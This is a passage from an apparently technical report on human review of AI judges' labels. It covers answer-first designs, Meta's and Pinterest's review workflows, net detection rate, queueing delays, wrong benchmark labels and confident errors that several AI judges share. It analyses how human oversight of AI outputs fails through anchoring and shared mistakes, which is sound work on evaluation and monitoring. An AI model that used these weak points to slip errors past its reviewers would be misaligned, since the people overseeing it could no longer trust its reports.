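One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people think for themselves: a button they had to press to see the AI's suggestion, and a 30-second wait before it appeared. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

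The table shows how often people found the ingredient. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | One of the three slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and they gave up some of the benefit when it was right. These effects nearly canceled out over all pictures, but they would not if the AI were wrong more often. If it were right on only 60% of pictures, the same effects would make people right on about 51% with the slower designs, 46% with immediate suggestions and 43% without AI. This assumes that people would react to a less accurate AI in the same way, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

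The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. People rated the slower designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An operator who chose a review screen by asking reviewers which one they preferred could therefore pick a bad one. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the slower designs than other people did.

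People who answer before seeing the AI's label can still switch to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, a net increase of nine. An operator who records both answers can count such switches and go back to the first answers if the second ones are worse.

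The AI's label can still be useful after people have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed a model's labels to annotators only after they had labeled the items themselves, and an expert later settled the disagreements. In batches of more than 10,000 items, the model had caught some that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. One of the production systems in the next section also begins with a blind review.

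Other tests of such designs have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people missed significantly more AI errors with one design than with another, but neither differed significantly from using none. Answering first also takes reviewers more time, which the operator could use for a second blind reviewer instead.

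### Training reviewers on the AI's mistakes

An operator could also show reviewers examples of the judge's mistakes before they start, but there is little evidence that this helps. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' diagnoses improved more with prompts at the moment of decision than with lessons about common reasoning errors. The DeepMind reviewers saw warnings that the AI's output could be misleading, and many still followed its wrong verdicts.

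Beck and colleagues' experiment partly tested whether seeing an AI's mistakes early helps reviewers. Half the participants saw three wrong suggestions in a row at the start and did no better afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. The results may differ because Beck and colleagues never told participants which of the first three suggestions were wrong, so anyone who missed the mistakes couldn't learn from them. Training that points out each mistake and explains how to recognize it could work better, particularly for rules that people tend to misapply.

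### Planted mistakes and good advice ignored

Any measure that makes reviewers more suspicious can also make them reject good labels. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is helpful and rejecting it when it isn't, so an operator needs to measure both. Suppose reviewers catch a share a of the judge's wrong labels and reject a share b of its right ones. On yes-or-no items, corrections then outnumber introduced errors only if

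(1 − j)a > jb.

If the judge is right on 60% of escalated items, reviewers improve the labels only if they catch wrong ones at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the judge is right on 90%, as it might be on a random sample, the ratio must be more than nine. A reviewer who distrusts the judge could therefore improve the labels in an escalation queue but make them worse in a random sample.

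One way to measure both rates is to plant labels in the queue that are known to be right or wrong. Beck and colleagues propose placing manipulated items throughout a task to see whether annotators notice them, and perhaps adapting the task in response. They haven't tested whether this makes people more careful. Reviewers who know that some labels are false might check more closely, but they might also start to doubt correct ones.

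Planted mistakes take up review time without producing new labels, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. Planted mistakes also make the judge look less accurate than it is. In a queue where the judge is right on 60% of items, replacing one item in ten with a planted mistake lowers the share of correct labels the reviewer sees to 54%.

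The planted mistakes also have to resemble the judge's real ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study usually caught typing errors, so an operator who planted only those could conclude that reviewers were checking carefully even if they missed most of the mistakes that matter.

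## Human review in two production systems

Meta uses blind review for every chatbot conversation in its evaluation sample. Luo and Gao describe the process and the accuracy of its labels. A team at Pinterest compared a single professional reviewer with a three-person vote and with AI models, using policy experts' labels as the reference.

### How Meta settles disagreements

Meta's chatbots answer customers on behalf of businesses, using each shop's catalogue, prices and written procedures. AI judges read whole conversations and decide whether the chatbot completed the customer's task and, if not, why. Luo and Gao distinguish capability gaps, where the chatbot could have answered but failed, from knowledge gaps, where the shop never supplied the information. In the delivery example, the chatbot had the policy but got it wrong, which is a capability gap. If the shop had never listed its delivery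 zones, that would be a knowledge gap, which only the shop could fix.

Each sampled conversation goes through up to four steps:

1. The AI judge and a human reviewer label it separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's label.
2. If the labels match, that label is final.
3. If they differ, the conversation goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before deciding.
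4. Meta's top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

Because a person reads every sampled conversation and a second person reads the disputed ones, this procedure saves no human time on the sample, and its benefit has to come from better labels.

First reviewers see both easy and hard conversations, so they have no warning that a particular one is difficult. Escalation reviewers see only disputes, and the judge's reasoning could anchor them. Luo and Gao don't compare these reviewers with others who work blind.

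### Accuracy of the combined workflow

The table shows how well each method identified completed tasks for two chatbots. Precision is the share of "completed" labels that were right, and recall is the share of completed tasks that received that label.

| | Judge alone | Reviewer alone | Combined workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | | | |
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
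| Recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| **Agent B** | | | |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The combined workflow was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the judge for Agent A and 6.7 points more accurate for Agent B. Luo and Gao had no confidence intervals or paired significance tests, so they don't claim that the improvement is statistically significant.

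The samples may have been small. Agent A's percentages fit a sample of only 78 conversations, with the judge right on 59 and the combined workflow right on 64. If that was the sample, the p-value would be about 0.06 even if the workflow corrected five of the judge's errors and introduced none. For Agent B, the figures for the judge and the combined workflow fit a sample of 120 conversations, with the workflow right on eight more than the judge. That difference would be significant only if the workflow introduced no more than two errors.

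We can also estimate the escalation reviewers' accuracy from the reported totals. If the judge and the first reviewers made independent mistakes, they disagreed on about 41% of Agent A's conversations and 38% of Agent B's. The escalation reviewers must then have been right on about 75% of these disputes for Agent A and 68% for Agent B, compared with 59% and 50% for the judge. If the judge and first reviewers often made the same mistakes, they disagreed less often, and the escalation reviewers must have been more accurate on the disputes to reach the same totals.

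When the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, it becomes the final label without further review. If their errors were independent, this would happen in about 8% of Agent A's conversations and 6% of Agent B's.

### Net detection rate

Accuracy can make a poor labeler look good when one answer is much more common than the other. Agent A's figures imply that it completed about a third of the tasks, so someone who answered "not completed" every time would be right 67% of the time. Reviewers working alone were barely more accurate, at 67.9%.

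Luo and Gao therefore prefer the net detection rate:

net detection rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is the same as recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that the labeler marks as positive. A perfect labeler scores 1, and someone who guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0. A negative score means the labeler marks real negatives as positive more often than real positives. Statisticians have used this measure, called Youden's J, since 1950.

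For Agent A, the table's figures imply a net detection rate of 0.40 for the judge, 0.38 for the reviewers and 0.62 for the combined workflow. For Agent B, the rates are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.57. The judge and the reviewers had the same accuracy on Agent B, but the judge was better at telling completed tasks from failed ones.

The measure also shows how much of a real change will appear in the results. If p is the true share of positives, the expected share of positive labels is

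false-positive rate + net detection rate × p.

With a net detection rate of 0.55, a chatbot update that reduces failures by 10 percentage points will appear to reduce them by 5.5. If the net detection rate were zero, the measured failure rate wouldn't change. Both results assume that the labeler's error rates stay the same after the update.

Meta had used its judge for more than a year before it first measured the net detection rate on live conversations. The rate for capability gaps was −0.022, so the judge detected them no better than chance. Tests of the system's separate parts had looked acceptable, and Luo and Gao write that the combined process with human reviewers had been making up for the judge's weakness. When a judge is no better than chance, its disagreement with a reviewer is no evidence that the reviewer is wrong, so escalating those disagreements does little good.

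Over three further audits, the judge's score rose to 0.55 on capability gaps and from 0.30 to 0.69 on knowledge gaps. People working with the judge scored 0.61 on capability gaps and 0.55 on knowledge gaps. If the difference on knowledge gaps is real, human review was making those labels worse. Luo and Gao suggest that a machine may be well suited to checking a shop's records systematically, though they have no margin of error for the comparison.

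They also tracked one chatbot in one locale for about four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.17 to 0.55 on four questions, and the reviewers' rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Meta was changing the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped. Over the next ten weeks, scores mostly leveled off, but the judge lost about two fifths of its gain on knowledge gaps.

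After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit's on every question. Luo and Gao call this result "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and say that nobody should report a net detection rate for the period. They don't explain the change. The reviewers may have stopped making mistakes, or the auditors may have started approving whatever label they saw, and the record would look the same either way. An operator could tell the two apart by hiding the earlier label from some auditors, or by giving auditors a few labels known to be wrong.

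### Test conversations in the queue

Meta tests reviewers by adding conversations with known labels to their queues without telling them which ones they are. It keeps adding settled disputes to this set, so the tests can include the kind of case that people and the judge have disagreed about.

Regular testing led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. The company also investigated the cause when scores dropped below a set level. After these investigations, the share of failed conversations that the labels caught rose from 58% to 80% for one product, and the share of knowledge gaps caught rose from 24% to 81% for another. Some of this recovery might have happened anyway, because an investigation starts when a score is unusually low.

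Short tests can also lead to the wrong people being promoted. Suppose 50 reviewers each judge 75% of items correctly and take a 20-item test. About five will score 90% or more by luck, though they are no better than the others at settling disputes. Repeating the tests reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if the known labels are wrong, since a reviewer who shares the mistake will pass.

### One reviewer, three reviewers or an expert

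Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks each of its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models label a daily sample for this purpose. It also compares the models with professional reviewers on test items that policy experts had labeled.

Pinterest keeps the actual scores confidential, so the table shows differences in percentage points from the score of one trained reviewer who is not a policy expert. The paper calls the net detection rate "informedness".

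| | Recall | False-positive rate | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | | | |
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +5.1 |
| Majority of three AI votes | −5.0 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −11.3 |
| **Policy B** | | | |
| Majority of three reviewers | +2.8 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| Majority of three AI votes | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
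| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.2 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −6.3 |

Three reviewers did better than one on every measure. The AI panel was slightly worse than one reviewer, so replacing its labels with one ordinary reviewer's would gain 1 to 2 points of net detection rate on these test sets. Gemini alone did better than the panel under both policies, and under policy B it did as well as three reviewers. However, it wrongly flagged acceptable content more often, which is a serious weakness when violations are rare.

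*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for adult content. A three-person majority was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, and its recall was 4.0 points higher. One AI model's recall was 22.6 points higher than the single reviewer's, so that reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of the violations in the test set.

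This suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same items. If one reviewer catches 75% of violations, a majority of three with independent errors would catch about 84%, a gain more than twice as large as the real one. If so, adding reviewers from the same pool would help little, but someone who understands the policy better might catch what they all miss.

Tian and colleagues rank content labelers by how much their labels can be trusted. Ordinary reviewers and AI models rank lowest, followed in ascending order by experienced team leads, specialists and the experts who write the policies. When a policy is ambiguous, those experts can decide what it should mean, but a vote among ordinary reviewers can't. The comparison can't measure the specialists' accuracy because it uses their labels as the reference. It also covers a general test set rather than items that a judge escalated.

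These results favor sending escalated items to two ordinary reviewers who work separately, and to an expert only if the two disagree. Annotators seem to have agreed on 63% of the chatbot answers that Jung and colleagues' AI judges abstained on. At that rate, the expert would review 37% of the escalated items. Someone would still have to check a sample of the agreed labels for shared mistakes.

Pinterest instead chooses items for expert review when a published figure moves suddenly. The AI labels the same sample again, and experts check the flagged items that affect the figure most. They concentrate on flagged items because even a low rate of wrong flags can inflate the figure when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 equally viewed posts break a rule. An AI that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts will flag about 190 posts, about 100 of them wrongly,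 so the reported rate will be almost twice the true one.

Experts who checked all 190 would remove the false alarms and leave 90 violations, which is 10% too few. Finding the other ten would mean reading more than 99,000 unflagged posts. Pinterest instead has people label a random subsample, from which it can estimate both of the AI's error rates. If necessary, it can then correct the published figure:

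true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / net detection rate.

In this example, the formula gives the true rate of 0.1% without anyone finding the missing posts. Pinterest has replaced three-person votes with AI labels for routine measurement. Tian and colleagues say this cut costs more than thirtyfold and delivered labels ten times faster.

### Time per item and waiting time

Review time varies greatly between tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people scored customer-service calls handled by AI. Each call took a reviewer about 24 to 36 minutes, so one person finished 10 to 15 in a six-hour day. Three people scored each of the 242 calls, which would take about 360 hours in total at 30 minutes per review. A senior annotator then settled the calls with the most disagreement. Long calls and calls with many errors took more time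 to score. If a judge tends to escalate such calls, an operator who plans with the average time will hire too few reviewers.

Waiting time depends on how much the review times vary as well as on their average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for items that arrive at random:

average wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time.

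Here ρ is the share of reviewers' time spent reviewing, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. Suppose a reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If every item takes 10 minutes, the average wait is 45 minutes. If nine items in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average review time is still 10 minutes, but the average wait is almost two and a half hours.

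The first factor makes the wait in a busy queue very sensitive to small changes in the escalation rate. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time and the operator raises the escalation rate from 15% to 18%, they will be busy 96% of the time, and the average wait will be six times as long.

Facebook's engineers saw a similar effect when they simulated the company's moderation queues (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *QUEST*). Moving one queue to another review center increased the center's work by about 3%, from 96.4% of its capacity to 99.6%. The average time from a post entering the queue to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

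Delay matters most when the AI's label has consequences in the meantime. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform where the AI first keeps or removes each post and may also send it to a person. A harmful post that the AI leaves up keeps doing damage while it waits for review. They cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

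A fixed threshold works badly here because it ignores how many posts are already waiting. It sends reviewers too many posts when the queue is long, and leaves them idle when they could be checking less doubtful ones. Lykouris and Weng's rule instead compares the expected harm from the AI's decision over the post's lifetime with the delay that one more review would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already in the queue. A post that few people will see might therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is long.

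Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it overstates the value of queuing a case for review. In a chatbot evaluation, a delay may only postpone the report, but a developer who publishes before the reviews are finished will lack labels for the hardest items.

Long queues might also make reviewers less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for people under pressure to let more AI outputs through unchecked and to spend less time on the rest. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of reviewers at work.

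*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a limit on each reviewer's daily work. The operator compares workloads with error rates for each type of task, sets the limit below the point where errors start to rise, and uses planted errors to check that it is still low enough. The limit keeps reviewers from rushing, but it doesn't stop the queue from growing. If the judge escalates 50 hours of work a day and reviewers can do 45, the backlog will be 100 hours after 20 working days, and a new item will wait more than two days. The operator then has to hire more reviewers, escalate less or accept the delay.

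Staff cuts can cause the same problem. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites employees who said that some of Meta's moderation teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. These teams moderate posts and are separate from the chatbot evaluation. If a team that was busy 80% of the time lost a third of its staff, the remaining staff would have 20% more work than they could finish, and the backlog would grow every day. Meta responded that its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. But the employees were worried about posts that need a nuanced decision, especially in languages other than English, and an average is weak evidence of how well the AI handles those.

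### Evidence on fatigue

There is some direct evidence that labels get worse over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave long runs of the same label more often as the work went on, which could mean they were paying less attention.

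Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation. The sharpest drop came near the end of a university term, when the students had tests and deadlines. The time between different students' labels for the same tweet also grew. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. The 0.98 is so high that they may have been discussing their answers, although the software hid each student's labels from the others. Agreement was not lower when labeling was faster, so a minimum time per item might not have helped. The study measured agreement, not accuracy.

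Experience may protect reviewers from losing accuracy within a single session. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowdworkers and experts tried to identify fake social media profiles. Both groups got faster as they went along, but only the crowdworkers' accuracy tended to fall.

Neither study gave people a queue of only hard items, which is what escalation reviewers face. An operator could test the effect of such a queue by randomly splitting reviewers into two groups and giving both the same escalated items, but mixing in ordinary ones for one group. The ordinary items could come from those the judge decided without escalating, so the extra work would also uncover some of its confident mistakes. But adding one ordinary item for every escalated one could nearly double the workload, so a team already busy more than half the time would need more reviewers or a lower escalation rate.

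## Disputed benchmark labels and the problem of knowing who is right

Meta and Pinterest measured their reviewers against labels from more senior people. Those labels can also be wrong, especially on hard items. An audit in *JEV-as-a-Judge* shows how much the choice of reference label can matter.

### An audit of 183 items

The audit compared Jev with GPT-6 on 990 items from three public benchmarks. RewardBench and JudgeBench contain pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. JudgeBench focuses on hard questions in reasoning, math, coding and expert knowledge. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether a given text supports an answer.

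The researchers selected every item on which at least one of the two judges contradicted the benchmark's label. The judges disagreed with each other on 108 of these items, so exactly one matched the label, and neither matched it on the other 55. The researchers added 20 controls from the 827 items on which both judges matched the label.

A member of the research team reviewed all 183 items without seeing the label, the judges' answers or the reason each item was on the list. The answers in each pair appeared in random order. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but not AI assistants. For pairs, the reviewer could also say that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. The table counts these three responses as undecided.

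| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The judges disagreed with each other** | | | |
| Reviewer sided with Jev | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewer sided with GPT-6 | 17 | 57 | 8 |
| Undecided | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| **Both judges contradicted the label** | | | |
| Reviewer sided with the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewer sided with the judges | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Undecided | 5 | 10 | 1 |

On the controls, the reviewer agreed with the label 18 times and was undecided twice.

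When the judges disagreed on JudgeBench, the reviewer confirmed the benchmark's label 57 times and overturned it once, so most of these disputes came from Jev's mistakes. When both judges contradicted a JudgeBench label, the reviewer usually couldn't choose, most often because both answers were acceptable. On HaluEval, the labels that both judges contradicted were usually wrong. In 23 cases, the text supported an answer labeled as hallucinated.

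### What one reviewer's labels can support

The researchers had planned to use a second human reviewer but used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 instead. Claude and the reviewer disagreed on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors settled them. The counts above include those decisions.

| | Jev's accuracy minus GPT-6's, benchmark labels | Same, human labels | GPT-6's net lead in items, human labels | Items the author settled |
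|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | −1.3 points | −3.0 points | 12 of 400 | 21 |
| JudgeBench | −14.6 points | −16.0 points | 56 of 350 | 15 |
| HaluEval | +0.8 points | −2.5 points | 6 of 240 | 3 |

GPT-6's lead under the human labels is statistically significant on all three benchmarks. But the significance tests account only for chance in which questions were sampled, and they assume the human labels are correct.

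Each decision changed from GPT-6 to Jev cuts GPT-6's lead by two items. On RewardBench, six such changes would erase the lead, and the author settled 21 items. On HaluEval, three would erase it, and the author settled three. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 would still lead by 7.4 points even if the author had wrongly favored it on all 15 settled items. One reviewer and an adjudicator are enough to show that GPT-6 is better on JudgeBench, but not to measure the small gaps on the other two benchmarks. Claude's agreement with the reviewer adds limited support because Claude may make the same mistakes as the judges.

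Correcting the labels raised the HaluEval scores much more than it widened the gap between the judges. Jev's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. The corrected scores could still be too high, because the audit checked only 20 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the label. It found no wrong labels among those 20, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% across the 827.

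### Checking labels that an algorithm flagged

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a much larger check, covering ten well-known datasets. The researchers' algorithm used a trained model's predicted probabilities to flag labels that were probably wrong. Each flagged item selected for review went to five crowdworkers, who chose the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

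On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the rate varied from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound recordings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reported a lower rate. GPT-5.4 searched authoritative sources to check 998 labels that other models had disputed, and found 23.8% of them wrong and 65.4% correct. These rates depend on how the researchers chose the items, so they don't show how many labels are wrong in a whole benchmark.

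People who agree that a label is wrong may not agree on a replacement. The workers rejected 2,916 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A majority chose the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them, and no option won a majority for 598.

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review 1,934 ImageNet photographs, including some the algorithm had not flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and still agreed on only 77% of the photographs before discussing the rest. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the photographs in ImageNet were unflagged, most of the errors were among those. The review raised the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet from 6% to about 20%.

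### When reviewers and the reference share mistakes

Reviewers' measured accuracy on escalated items depends on whether their mistakes overlap with those in the reference. Let r be the accuracy of the reference labels on yes-or-no items. As before, h is the reviewers' accuracy and j is the judge's. If the reference errors are independent of the reviewers' and the judge's, then

measured gain on escalated items = (2r − 1)(h − j).

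With reference labels that are 75% accurate, a real gain of 10 percentage points appears as a gain of 5. Independent label errors therefore make review look less useful than it is, but they don't make a harmful review process look helpful.

When reviewers make the same errors as the reference labels, review can appear to raise accuracy while actually lowering it. Suppose the reviewers and the people who made the reference labels give the same wrong answer on 20 of 100 escalated items and the right answer on the other 80. The AI judge gets those 20 items right, along with 65 of the others. Its true accuracy is 85% and the reviewers' is 80%, so review lowers accuracy by 5 points. Measured against the faulty reference labels, however, the reviewers score 100% and the judge 65%, so review appears to raise accuracy by 35 points.

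This risk is greatest when the reviewers and the people who set the reference labels have similar knowledge and use the same sources. Accuracy is undefined for questions with several acceptable answers, such as some of the undecided JudgeBench items.

AI-generated reference labels have the same problem. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one source generated both the training labels and the labels used to test the trained model. A labeler from a different model family disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels. Measured against the original labels, the trained model was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 items and 12.2% of the rest. A second labeler of a different kind can therefore help find doubtful labels, but someone still has to work out which label is right.

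### Expert panels, later outcomes and built-in answers

Experts can correct mistakes that ordinary reviewers share. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) studied a benchmark that asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had helped produce its labels. The researchers had a newer model recalculate the scores and chose 50 items where the new and original labels differed especially widely. Physicians then worked out most of these scores without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels 74% of the time and the originals 20%.

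Only one physician reviewed each item, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. A panel could measure that, but its members might share training and assumptions, and so make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), adjudicators first look for factual errors in a section of a medical answer on their own. They then read comments from earlier annotators and an AI judge in case they missed something.

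A later outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In the delivery example, the operator could check whether the parcel arrived within three days. But a storm can delay a parcel even if the chatbot stated the policy correctly, so the outcome doesn't always answer the question the judge was asked. Many evaluation tasks, such as choosing the better summary, have no later outcome to check.

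Researchers can also build items with a known answer, for example by inserting an error into a correct response. The label is available immediately, but it may be wrong if the change has an unexpected effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a benchmark that pairs a very short correct answer with a detailed one containing an inserted flaw. The detailed answer can still be better overall because the short one leaves out so much.

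Land and Bikel looked for such labels in seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. For each item, they fitted two curves, one in which an extremely capable model would always match the label and one in which it never would. If the second curve fitted better, they flagged the label. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. However, GPT-5.4 made this assessment by combining the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method could flag a correct label and the check could confirm the flag.

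### Confident errors that judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that AI judges often make the same mistakes. They took the 12 most confident errors that one AI judge, Jev, made on each of seven sets of human ratings, and checked how three other AI judges had rated the same 84 items. The other judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often those judges gave that answer on similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's answer 94.8% of the time.

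A pipeline that escalates only low-confidence items would never send these errors to a person, and escalating items on which a second AI judge disagrees would rarely catch them either.

Some of the AI judges' apparent errors may not be errors. Raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items from datasets with several raters, and the label was their average rating, rounded. On HaluEval, judges that jointly contradicted the label were usually right. Rao and Callison-Burch also found repeated errors on items where the human raters were unanimous, so disagreement between raters can't explain all the errors.

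The same uncertainty affects *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Jev assigned a probability of 100% to its answer on 2,332 items. According to the benchmark labels, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of these answers from Jev contradicted the label, and comparing the two models can't show how many of those labels were wrong.

A person has to check items on which the models agree. For *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert reviewed 400 product labels that most models on an AI panel had supported and overturned 12 (3.0%). The expert could see the majority's label, so the true error rate may be higher. Escalating items for low confidence or for disagreement between the final labels might not have sent any of the 12 to a reviewer.

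### Reusing the labels to train or recalibrate a judge

Developers may use labels from human review to train the next version of a judge. If those labels are unreliable on hard items, the new judge can also get worse on easy ones, a problem Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call "hard case bias". Hard items often have features in common, so a model can learn a false pattern from their labels and apply it to similar easy items. Errors spread randomly over all items are less harmful because they don't form a pattern. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's mathematical results concern older learning methods. Some of these methods become more resistant to hard case bias as the training set grows, but others may not.

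Ye and colleagues trained one version of a recent model on the original medical scores and another on the recalculated ones. The second was 13.5 percentage points more accurate on items that physicians had labeled. The experiment shows that correcting labels can help, but it didn't test whether wrong labels on hard items do more damage than wrong labels elsewhere.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on difficult human-preference examples made models worse. It concludes that wrong labels were not the main cause, and offers as evidence that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. This evidence is limited, because reversing every label in that group makes the labels more accurate only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore doesn't rule out harm from a large minority of wrong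 labels.

Leaving out a few hard items may be safer. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, removing the hardest 4% to 6% of sentences from the training data slightly improved a model that finds medical information in text. Removing more did not improve it further.

Noisy labels can also distort a judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of a group of yes-or-no items and reports 90% confidence. If the reviewers' labels are only 75% accurate and the errors are independent, the judge will appear to be right on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. Recalibrating on those labels would lower its confidence to 70%, and it would escalate more items than necessary. If reviewers copy the judge's labels, the judge will appear more accurate than it is and may escalate too few.

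The distortion was large on HaluEval. The average gap between GPT-6's confidence and its accuracy was 12.3 percentage points using the benchmark's labels, but 1.0 point after the human corrections. Jev's gap fell from 7.0 points to 1.7. The researchers had fitted a standard adjustment to Jev's confidence using 32 HaluEval items with their original labels. This adjustment would lower a confidence of 95% to about 66%, so a pipeline with a threshold of 90% would start sending items at that confidence level to people.

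## Medical imaging, where later outcomes show who was right

Most of the reference labels so far came from other people's opinions. In breast screening, by contrast, a biopsy or several years of follow-up shows whether a woman had cancer. Screening services also have a set procedure for disputed cases, and researchers have tested it with an AI as one of the X-ray readers.

### Two readers and a panel

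Most screening services outside the United States use double reading, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains. Two specialists each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. If they disagree, another reader or a panel makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Some services send every suspected cancer to arbitration, even if both readers agree.

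Disagreement between radiologists is a useful trigger for escalation. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that one of the two radiologists had scored the X-ray as negative in 23% of the cancers detected by screening. But the panels that review these disagreements also dismiss real cancers. Women whose cases the panel dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both radiologists had cleared. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists had discussed 26.1% of interval cancers (those found between two screenings) at a consensus conference after the earlier screening, compared with about 10% of all cases.

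### What panels did with an AI's flags

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on arbitration with an AI. The study used past X-rays of 45,602 women from two London screening centers to compare the original two readers with a workflow in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at the images first, then saw the earlier opinions and any areas the AI had marked.

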